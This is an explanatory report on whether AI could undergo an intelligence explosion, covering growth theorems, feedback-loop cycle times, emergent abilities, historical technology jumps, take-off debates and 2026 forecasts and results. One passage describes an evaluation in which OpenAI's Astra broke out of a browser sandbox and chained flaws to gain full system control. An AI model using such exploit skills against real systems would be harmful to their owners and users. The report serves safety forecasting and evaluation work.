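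Non-singular growth can be more dramatic than singular growth. Ord compares two extreme processes. In one, cycle times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each cycle multiplies A by 2 to the power A. In the other, cycle times shrink very slightly faster, and each cycle adds less than the one before (1, then 1/2, then 1/3). Only the second is singular. If A starts at 1 and the first cycle takes one year in both, the first process reaches a number with 620 digits in just over two years, while the second takes about a century to reach infinity. Whether growth is singular is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous it would be in the meantime.

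Doubling time, the more familiar measure, cannot replace generation time in the theorem. A cycle that takes one month and doubles A has the same doubling time as a cycle that takes two months and quadruples it. If each cycle takes two months and the gain per cycle keeps growing, the doubling time falls towards zero, but A never reaches infinity.

A fixed delay also limits how much a company can gain by doing more research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, a small gain leads to ever larger gains in later cycles. Extra staff and chips can speed this up, but during each delay the gain can grow at most by a factor equal to the ratio. With a ratio of 2 and a delay of six months, a gain can at most double every six months. Burtsev assumes the six-month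 delay, as no one has measured the true figure.

### How long real cycles take

AI companies have several feedback loops of very different lengths. The lengths below come mainly from Ord and Chan and colleagues.

| What AI improves | Length of one cycle | Can it shrink? |
|---|---|---|
| The software around a model, such as an agent's tools and instructions | As little as seconds | Already short, but the gains probably run out quickly if the model stays the same |
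| An existing model, through more post-training | Shorter than training from scratch | Yes, though it is unclear how far repeated post-training can take one model |
| A new model trained from scratch | Months, with training runs of 3 months or more | Yes, if the company uses efficiency gains to shorten training |
| Chips and data centres | Years | AI can speed up design more easily than manufacturing and construction |
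| A successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips | Decades | Probably the hardest to shorten, because it requires new physical technology |

An explosion could not run for long on the shortest loop alone, in which an agent keeps rewriting its own instructions. The agent might improve for a while, but its underlying model would limit what better instructions could achieve. Each new model could allow further progress, so the speed of the short loop would depend on the much slower loop that trains models.

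A company can shorten its training runs by giving up some improvement in model quality. When a new method makes training twice as efficient, the company can train a better model in the same time, or an equally good model in half the time. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much choosing shorter runs would slow acceleration. It assumes that software has to double in efficiency about five times before research goes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company also has to halve its training time, which requires a sixth doubling. Acceleration therefore continues but takes about 20% longer.

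Retraining causes a much longer delay if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. In one version of Forethought's simple model, software goes to infinity in 5 months if better algorithms take effect immediately. With retraining, this takes 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days, and 10 months if it lasts 30 days. The model can reach infinity only because it sets no minimum cycle length. It also assumes that a company can split training across enough chips to finish sooner. If some of the work has to happen in sequence, retraining could cause a longer delay.

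The length of training runs also affects Chan and colleagues' calculation that progress could become ten times as fast within about 18 months of full automation. They assumed that software efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months and that each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, so the ninth takes about two weeks. To keep up that pace with three-month training runs, each new model would have to include about six doublings, making it 64 times as efficient as the last. Otherwise, much of the progress would have to come from shorter runs or from changes that require no retraining. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence on how much such slow steps would limit progress.

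### Four phases and several ceilings

Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would have four phases:

1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at its familiar pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. Growth is faster than exponential, because the growth rate keeps rising.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Ability grows exponentially again, but much faster than before.
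4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The third phase depends on each cycle improving ability by about the same percentage. If each cycle added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the cycles stopped getting shorter. If the percentage gains kept rising, growth would stay faster than exponential even with cycles of constant length. Ord expects roughly constant percentages, but no evidence from automated research confirms this.

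A standard equation for growth with a ceiling K is

dA/dt = k × A × (1 − A/K)

When ability is at 1% of the ceiling, it grows only 1% more slowly than it would with no ceiling, a difference far too small to detect with current measures of AI progress. If ability is doubling every month at that point, it will reach half the ceiling in less than seven months. The fourth phase would therefore be hard to predict from data collected in the third.

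An intelligence explosion could end well before it reaches the limits on prediction that Benthall described, which even a perfect reasoner would face. Discussions of superintelligence often assume instead that it would end only at the limits of intelligence itself. But the best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible program. Training data may lack knowledge that people have never put into words, and the first AI system may have flaws that its successors cannot overcome. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels, and neither would necessarily produce a perfectly rational machine.

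Some of these ceilings can move. In Burtsev's model, each ceiling applies to a particular approach to AI, and a breakthrough such as a new type of AI model can raise it. Self-sustaining acceleration might then start, slow as the approach runs out of improvements, and start again after the next breakthrough, so a slowdown would not show that acceleration had ended for good.

### What it means for a measure to reach infinity

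Chess ratings show more clearly than the Epoch Capabilities Index how the same progress can be steady on one scale and explosive on another. A rise of 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds grow exponentially.

The choice of scale matters less when testing for singular growth than when testing for faster-than-exponential growth, where it can change the answer. If a quantity goes to infinity on some date, its logarithm goes to infinity on the same date, although much more slowly. Ord concludes that researchers looking for singular growth do not have to choose between a measure and its logarithm.

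A different kind of rescaling can remove an infinity. Suppose a system gets 90% of its tasks right, then 99%, then 99.9%. It makes one mistake in every 10 tasks, then one in 100, then one in 1,000. If it becomes perfect, the number of tasks per mistake is infinite, but the success rate has only gone from 99.9% to 100%.

METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the number of tasks a model completes per mistake. A model with an infinite horizon could complete tasks of the tested kind perfectly, however long they were. It could still be poor at learning from a few examples or inventing something new, and other systems might solve harder problems of the same kind with less compute. Greater reliability would not necessarily shorten the improvement cycle, since the horizon measures the length of tasks, not the model's speed.

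Algorithmic efficiency has a similar weakness. With unlimited efficiency, a company could run as many AI researchers as it liked, but they might still fail at work whose results no computer can score. Chan and colleagues find it unclear how a single measure should combine efficiency, which reduces the computation needed for the same work, with capability, which makes new work possible. Until researchers settle this, a model can predict that A will reach infinity without predicting what AI systems could then do.

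### Why past returns cannot settle the outcome

Returns to research over a limited period can show that progress is accelerating, but not that it will run away. In Solomonoff's example, the versions with and without a one-month minimum are identical for the first 46.5 months. Someone who had measured every doubling during that time could not tell which version was true. The theorem depends on the sum of all future cycle times, and faster growth later can make up for slow growth in one period.

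Rising growth rates don't guarantee a singularity either. If AI ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, and kept adding 10 percentage points to the rate each month, it would be about 80 million times its starting level after two years but would never become infinite. Under the standard smooth equation, growth that speeds up like this would have to reach infinity in a finite time.

The same applies to estimates of the loop's strength, since a value above 1 may not last. Ord treats such a value as evidence for an explosion, but wants it combined with data on how the returns are changing and how far generation times can fall. Companies could report this data to regulators. Even then, measures of AI ability may be too rough to show which side of the threshold a loop is on.

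In Burtsev's model, progress may still look slow and ordinary after a loop has become self-sustaining, because the effect takes several cycles to build up.

Ord's theorem contains no estimate of the minimum generation time, the gain per cycle or the height of the ceiling. It also describes one loop at a time, although a company runs several interacting loops at once. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested the smooth models on growth of a few percent a year, far slower than growth would be in an explosion.

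Growth that stays finite could still cause harm, since, as Ord points out, even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, ability never exceeds a fixed ceiling, but it climbs from 50% to 80% of that ceiling in less than six months, compared with 72 years without feedback. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate what the model allows, so the scenario is not a forecast.

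## How sudden jumps can happen without a feedback loop

AI could leap well above its earlier trend even if people did all the research. A strictly scored test can make a gradual gain look abrupt. A new idea can beat every earlier method, or make much better use of chips that companies already own. A small gain in ability can also have a huge effect if it takes a system past some threshold in the outside world.

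### Abilities that appear suddenly in tests

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until they had about 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

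A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced most of these jumps. The arithmetic test gave no credit for an answer with one wrong digit. When they scored GPT-3 models by how close each answer came to the right one, the improvement was gradual. On one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

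Later work suggests that scoring explains many of the jumps but not all. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tasks on which models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the score allowed partial credit. In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained the same small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run either learned the skill or failed to. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but a developer who trained only one model of each size would see a sudden jump.

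A 2026 example is consistent with both views. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, did so very reliably. The formal version of the test gave half marks for partial control of the browser, so all-or-nothing scoring does not fully explain the jump. But a score with only three levels could still hide a lot of gradual progress.

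Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. A person could do the task in two hours, or check an AI system's attempt in ten minutes and have the system try again if the attempt failed.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Attempts per success | Checking time per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 194 | 32 hours |
| 95% | 8% | 13 | 2.2 hours |
| 99% | 60% | 1.7 | 17 minutes |

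At 95% reliability per step, using the system takes slightly longer than doing the task by hand. At 99%, it saves more than an hour and a half. Reliability has improved smoothly, and Schaeffer and colleagues would be right that a gentler score shows this. But the jump in usefulness to the employer is also real, since a tool that was useless last year now does most of the job. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that the system never notices its own. A system that can catch and repair its errors would become useful at a lower reliability.

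### New ideas and the historical record

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examines how often technology advances in sudden jumps. It covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measures each jump by how many years early it came compared with the previous trend. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five, so it came 95 years early.

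They found 88 jumps of at least ten years' worth of progress, 39 of them of at least a hundred. Many of these were in trends so patchy that a departure from them meant little. Only 14 of the hundred-year jumps broke clearly from a well-defined trend, and ten events caused all 14. On average, a trend had about one such jump per thousand years, yet these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so they treat their rates as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

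Only some of the ten events owed much to a new idea. The clearest cases in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) are nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 a ceramic unexpectedly reached roughly that limit, and the next year a related one worked above 90 degrees. By contrast, the steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship largely because its engineer wanted to build it, and its owners never filled its holds. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles into the air; the previous known record was about one mile. Germany may simply have been the first to want such a gun, which was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

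Jumps were most common in features that were not the main point of a product. Trends in these features, such as a ship's size or a gun's rate of fire, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This is mildly reassuring about AI, because companies spend heavily on improving the general ability of their models and have probably made most of the easy gains. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, contained no jump of ten years or more, though the image recognition data covered only a couple of years.

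However, ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, ten years of progress is a 59,000-fold gain. A discovery that made training 100 times as efficient overnight would equal only about four years of progress, so the study would not count it. The study therefore provides little evidence about jumps of a few years, which would be large enough to make a safety test or a law inadequate.

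A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had a jump at the same time as such a change. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year and then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a sudden breakthrough in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress, with or without a feedback loop.

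Ideas can come suddenly. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) recounts that the remark irritated Leo Szilard, who worked out the key idea of the nuclear chain reaction within 24 hours. But building the first bomb took another 12 years, further discoveries and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. An AI company might not have to wait for new factories before using a new algorithm.

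### Computing power that already exists

AI researchers use the term "overhang" for a stock of resources that a new method could suddenly exploit. For example, if someone finds a way to run each AI worker with a tenth of the computing power, a company can run ten times as many on the same chips as soon as it installs the new software.

A chip can be busy all day running an inefficient method. The gap between that method and the best possible one is an unused resource, even though chips are expensive and companies leave few of them idle. Nobody knows how large that gap is. A method can cause only one such jump, because the extra workers use up the gain and the company then needs another discovery or more chips. The jump is smaller if the method helps only in training runs bigger than today's.

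Mathematics offered a clear example in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had an internal version of its Astra model attempt problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. It solved ten of them for under $2,000 each, according to Willison (2026), who points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had spent the same money on without success. Soon afterwards, older models solved at least one of the ten. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had proved the existence of non-sofic groups, one of the ten results, in their ordinary chat windows. The older models had this ability before anyone used it in this way, although knowing that a problem has a solution makes it considerably easier to solve.

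In November, volunteers did something similar through Left to Solve, a website launched by an engineering student in France. Anyone with a subscription to an AI coding tool can use the site to set the tool to work on open problems. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences and were far from famous. In some cases, the AI had correctly proved a statement that someone had mistranslated into computer code. The total is therefore a poor measure of important discoveries, but it grew to 2,616 within days without anyone having to train a model or build a data centre.

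### Thresholds in the outside world

When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some escape through the surface of the metal, and others split more nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If 1,000 nuclei split at the start and k is below 1, the reaction dies out after a total of

1,000 ÷ (1 − k)

splits. That is 10,000 if k is 0.9 and 100,000 if k is 0.99. If k is 1.01, the reaction no longer dies out by itself, and after 1,000 rounds it is about 21,000 times as intense as at the start. A change of 0.02 in k has turned a reaction that fades into one that grows until something stops it.

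A little extra metal can raise k above 1, because a larger lump has less surface for its volume and a smaller share of the neutrons escapes. In a bomb, k can be close to 2, and each round takes about ten billionths of a second. Eighty doublings, enough to split roughly a kilogram of uranium, would take less than a millionth of a second.

A nuclear chain reaction is a feedback loop among neutrons, but the research that produced nuclear weapons had no such loop, because existing bombs did not help researchers design new ones. Nuclear weapons were still the most striking jump in recent technology. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT per unit of weight to twice its power. Grace reports that the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure. The threshold explains only part of this jump, because fission also draws on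 a far more concentrated form of energy than chemical explosives do.

Thresholds can cause sudden jumps without any feedback. An unpowered missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first rocket that could cross it was bound to be far faster than any plane. Rockets had been getting faster for years, but they didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until 1957, when their range was long enough and the record jumped to around 10,000 knots. Someone who compared the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted the jump.

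Computer security has similar thresholds. An attacker who breaks into a web browser may still be trapped in its sandbox, a sealed-off area that keeps a compromised program away from the rest of the computer. An AI system that can breach the browser but not the sandbox is of limited use to the attacker. If it becomes slightly more skilled and can breach both, it can take over the machine.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on take-off

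Two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, have argued for years about whether the most powerful AI will arrive abruptly. In the 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano proposed a test based on world output, the value of everything the world's economies produce. Take-off is continuous, or "slow", if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling. If no four-year doubling comes first, Yudkowsky's view that the change will be abrupt is closer to the truth.

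Even Christiano's slow version would be far faster than current growth. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, which doubles it in around 23 years. Doubling it in four years requires growth of 19% a year. Christiano therefore expects AI to transform the economy visibly before the most dramatic phase begins, while Yudkowsky thinks the economy may look fairly ordinary until very late.

Christiano's best argument is that a slightly worse version of a powerful technology usually comes first. If an AI system could do all of a company's research, a weaker one could have done much of it a year earlier, and investors would already have paid to build and use it. So large jumps should be rare wherever many people compete to improve the same thing. The AI Impacts data fit this fairly well, because the jumps cluster in features that few people were trying to maximise.

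Yudkowsky's best argument comes from human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same general structure, yet only humans have built cities and landed on the Moon. If a modest change in design can have such an effect, AI systems might also gain little practical power for a long time and then a great deal at once. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so large improvements in that ability were still available. AI companies are selecting for useful ability every day. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether there is still some crucial ingredient that developers are not already trying to improve.

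Yudkowsky also objects to using economic output as a warning sign. He argues that regulation and slow-moving firms could keep capable AI out of most of the economy until the AI no longer needs the cooperation of regulators or firms. This is a good reason to prepare before economic output doubles within a four-year period, but it does not show that AI ability itself will jump.

Christiano and Yudkowsky have tested their views on a smaller question, whether an AI system would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In 2022, Christiano published a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky one of at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold standard in July 2025. The result favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two. It shows that progress was faster than Christiano expected, but not that it was discontinuous.

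In November 2026, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) notes that some forecasters had recently expected it to remain unsolved until 2035. Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, compared the proof to a private company producing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet suitable for weapons, though the same process might soon produce uranium that is. He expects the methods to work on anything that a computer can definitely test, including ways to improve AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Mixed results on open-ended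 research give this some support.

### The wave of solved problems in mathematics

The Riemann proof was one of many such results. djbinder (2026) reports in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems and people relying heavily on them solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and considers this unprecedented in the history of science.

The number of solved problems jumped, but AI ability need not have risen as abruptly. A proof with one gap does not count, so mathematics has the same all-or-nothing scoring as the 50-step task. Mathematics also had a backlog of open problems that had built up over more than a century, and a model good enough to solve some of them could solve all the ones within its reach in a few weeks.

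OpenAI's release of October 6, 2026 shows how little computing new mathematical results had come to require. The company gave its model 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of OpenAI's most expensive public chat service. Only 21% were counterexamples, which are often easier to find by brute search than general proofs are. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) points out that the company has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders cannot easily tell how far the remaining problems are beyond the model's ability, and so whether the next model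 will solve many more or only a few.

These results fit parts of both views on take-off. The wave was sudden and had little visible effect on the wider economy, as Yudkowsky would expect. But anyone watching mathematics had already seen weaker versions of the ability. As djbinder recalls, a few years ago people were mocking models for failing to multiply numbers, and the Olympiad medals came about a year before the wave.

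### OpenAI's first "Critical" rating

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in Astra. It had rated earlier models no higher than "High". On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this first "Critical" rating, which calls for stronger safeguards. A model qualifies if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

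Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can build attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while generating much less text, and during the test it used two previously unknown flaws in an attack. Experts then had it attack a well-defended browser and operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

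Any change from High to Critical is a jump, because the scale has no level in between. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, about seven months before the Critical rating, and steady improvement over that time could have produced the same ratings. A perfect benchmark score does not help settle whether the improvement was sudden, because it shows only that the test was too easy to measure the limits of Astra's ability. The working attacks are better evidence of a real change, because each required Astra to get past several defences in turn. They show that its ability crossed an important threshold, but not how quickly.

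### Claude Mythos Preview and human research

Anthropic used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare its models' recent rate of improvement with their earlier rate. With Mythos Preview included, the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which model marked the start of the recent period. The range is wide partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different choice of benchmarks could have changed the result.

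Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend that had been rising by 13.6 points a year, so the model arrived roughly five months ahead of the trend. That is noticeable for a company that releases several models a year, but tiny on the AI Impacts scale.

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the faster progress. The people behind the gains it could identify confirmed in interviews that they had made the advances without much help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research. It gave outside reviewers more information. Staff had also credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions during its first weeks of use. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than, or different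 from, what people had first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

A company has an interest in finding that its model has not crossed a threshold for automated research, and interviews depend on people's memories of who contributed what. Anthropic also said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. Still, its explanation is plausible, because the models that could have helped build Mythos Preview were considerably weaker.

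### Telling a breakthrough from a feedback loop

Outsiders cannot tell from a single release whether a jump came from an isolated breakthrough or a feedback loop. Suppose a company's models have been gaining 10 points per release, and the next one gains 15. After an isolated breakthrough, the following gains would probably return to about 10. If a feedback loop were getting stronger, they might be 18, 22 and 27. Outsiders would therefore need to see at least two or three more releases. Even then, faster gains could have other causes. A breakthrough can start a faster trend by itself, as the new superconductors did, and growth in staff or computing can also speed up progress.

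The order of events is more informative, because if a loop is responsible, AI's contribution to research should rise before the models start to improve faster. AI can speed up the development of a new model only through models that already exist, so, as Anthropic notes, Mythos Preview's scores can't show its own effect on research. Human discoveries may have started an acceleration that AI then continued. That could reconcile Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview with METR's later finding that AI probably caused most of the company's acceleration since October 2025, because METR's study also covered newer models, which Mythos Preview could have helped to build.

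Companies could run experiments to tell whether a jump came from a breakthrough or a feedback loop. They could test for a breakthrough by training smaller models with and without the new methods. If removing one or two changes eliminates most of the gain, those changes are the source, and company records should show whether a person or an AI system thought of them. They could test for a loop by giving randomly chosen research teams an older AI model for several months and comparing their discoveries with those of teams using the current one. A breakthrough that came from an AI system would show up in both experiments.

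Anthropic first checks for overall acceleration, reasoning that if its models are not improving faster than before, AI cannot be speeding up progress. This is sensible as long as progress would have stayed steady without AI. But if ideas are getting harder to find, human research alone would slow down, and AI could be contributing a lot just by keeping progress steady.

Public records of discoveries provide a rough check from outside the AI companies. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) compares several fields up to August. Reports of security flaws had risen sharply. OpenSSL, software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, had 6 disclosed flaws in 2025 and 39 in just over seven months of 2026, and AI had found at least 18 of those. But seven measures of progress in algorithms, including the time needed to train a small language model and the strength of the Stockfish chess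 program, showed no clear acceleration. AI had become much better at making discoveries in some fields without visibly speeding up the algorithmic progress that would feed a loop. However, AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, and the comparison ends before the largest wave of mathematical results.

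## Why the timing and size of an explosion are hard to forecast

Small differences in the feedback between AI and AI research lead to huge differences in algorithmic efficiency within a few years. The feedback loop can be modeled as dA/dt = k × A^r, where A is algorithmic efficiency. The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its starting level for different values of r, assuming that compute stays fixed and efficiency starts out tripling every year.

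| Exponent | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 5 years | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 38 | 80 | never |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 81 | 243 | never |
| 1.1 | 3.2 | 12 | 326 | about 2,900 | about 9 years |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 18 | about 38,000 | already infinite | about 4.5 years |

For exponents above 1, the time to infinity in years is

1 ÷ ((r − 1) × ln 3)

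Infinity here only marks the date by which the equation must have stopped working.

After one year, the highest and lowest rows differ by less than a quarter, while published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. Checking whether the growth rate is changing is a more sensitive test. With an exponent of 1.1, the growth rate rises by about 12% in the first year, and with 0.9 it falls by about 10%. But METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up, the best available for any company, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. It also includes the effects of extra staff and chips, which the equation holds fixed.

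Under this equation, estimates of the loop's strength also allow for either an explosion within five years or none at all. The rates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues list imply strengths from 0.47 to 1.18, which correspond to exponents of about 0.74 to 1.09 if β is 0.5. The highest value comes from the estimate of tenfold progress a year. At that pace, the equation reaches infinity in just under five years with an exponent of 1.09, but never does with an exponent of 0.74.

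### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers are divided too. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them, conducted in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest were at other companies or nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether and how AI would automate AI research, whether companies would release such systems, and what the risks were.

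Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same path, in which coding assistants gradually become autonomous researchers. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could recursively improve themselves, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Compute was the constraint that came up most often.

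The main division was between company and university researchers. Most company researchers saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. The participants' explanations for this split supported both sides. People at the companies have watched earlier objections fail one after another, and academics risk looking like cranks if they discuss an explosion. But believers are more likely to join AI companies, and companies that depend on investors have reason to exaggerate.

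The proportions are a poor guide to the views of AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, most of whom did not take part, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. A single author developed the categories for analysing the interviews, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the main comparisons.

Participants also described what would change their minds. One suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold gain, but only in informal polls and interviews, so it is uncertain whether a milestone that sounded decisive in 2025 has already been reached.

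### Forecasts of different events

Several sources give numerical forecasts. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight people with experience in AI research or forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting world events. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a personal estimate based on public information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a larger survey from April and May 2026. These forecasts appear to contradict each other because they are about different things.

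| Source | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR, August 2025 | Before 2029, effective compute grows as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024 | Median of 20% for experts, 8% for superforecasters |
| Clark, May 2026 | By the end of 2028, an AI system exists that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved | 60% or more |
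| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Most of its panel agrees that a commercially available AI system outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Median of 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

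METR's event is a threefold acceleration in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a company uses twice as much compute and its new algorithms need only half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The event could therefore happen partly through spending on chips, though both groups thought a sharp acceleration in that spending was unlikely. The two-year period would have to begin by the end of 2026, but most of the growth could come near the end of the period.

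Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defines the event by what an AI system can do and sets no minimum speed, so a system that took three years to build a slightly better successor would count. Clark thinks AI could reach this point without inventing radically new ideas. In one benchmark Clark cites, AI systems improve small language models through extra training. By April 2026 the best scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions made by human researchers. Clark also gave a 30% chance of automated research by 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

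The criteria for the Forecasting Research Institute's event are much harder to meet. They cover every office occupation and require a product to be on sale, so an AI system that a company used only internally would not count, even if it did all of the company's research. The median years also assume that the event happens this century. If we include the 20% chance that it doesn't, the date by which the experts give it a 50% chance is closer to the late 2050s.

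Clark's 60%, the superforecasters' 8% and the 2050 estimate are compatible. AI might be able to build its own successor by 2028, but speed up progress less than threefold because ideas are getting harder to find, and still take decades to master the last few professions.

Some of the disagreement is real, though. In METR's survey, the experts gave a median chance of over 18% to each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year. The superforecasters gave each less than 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups were asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Many experts took such an acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability, while superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to dampen its effects. But with so few participants, one or two unusual answers could shift a median considerably.

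### The record of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known detailed forecast, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. When they published it in April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were later. Many readers missed the distinction. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less can still think the event will probably happen after 2030.

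In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* put the median date for full automation of coding three to five years later than its authors' previous estimate. It attributes most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to new data. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The term refers to the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

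*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a self-assessment of the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. The pace varied widely between measures. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real software repairs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

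A clerical error can also change whether progress appears ahead of or behind a forecast. METR's 80% time horizon had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the forecast's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which contained a mistake.

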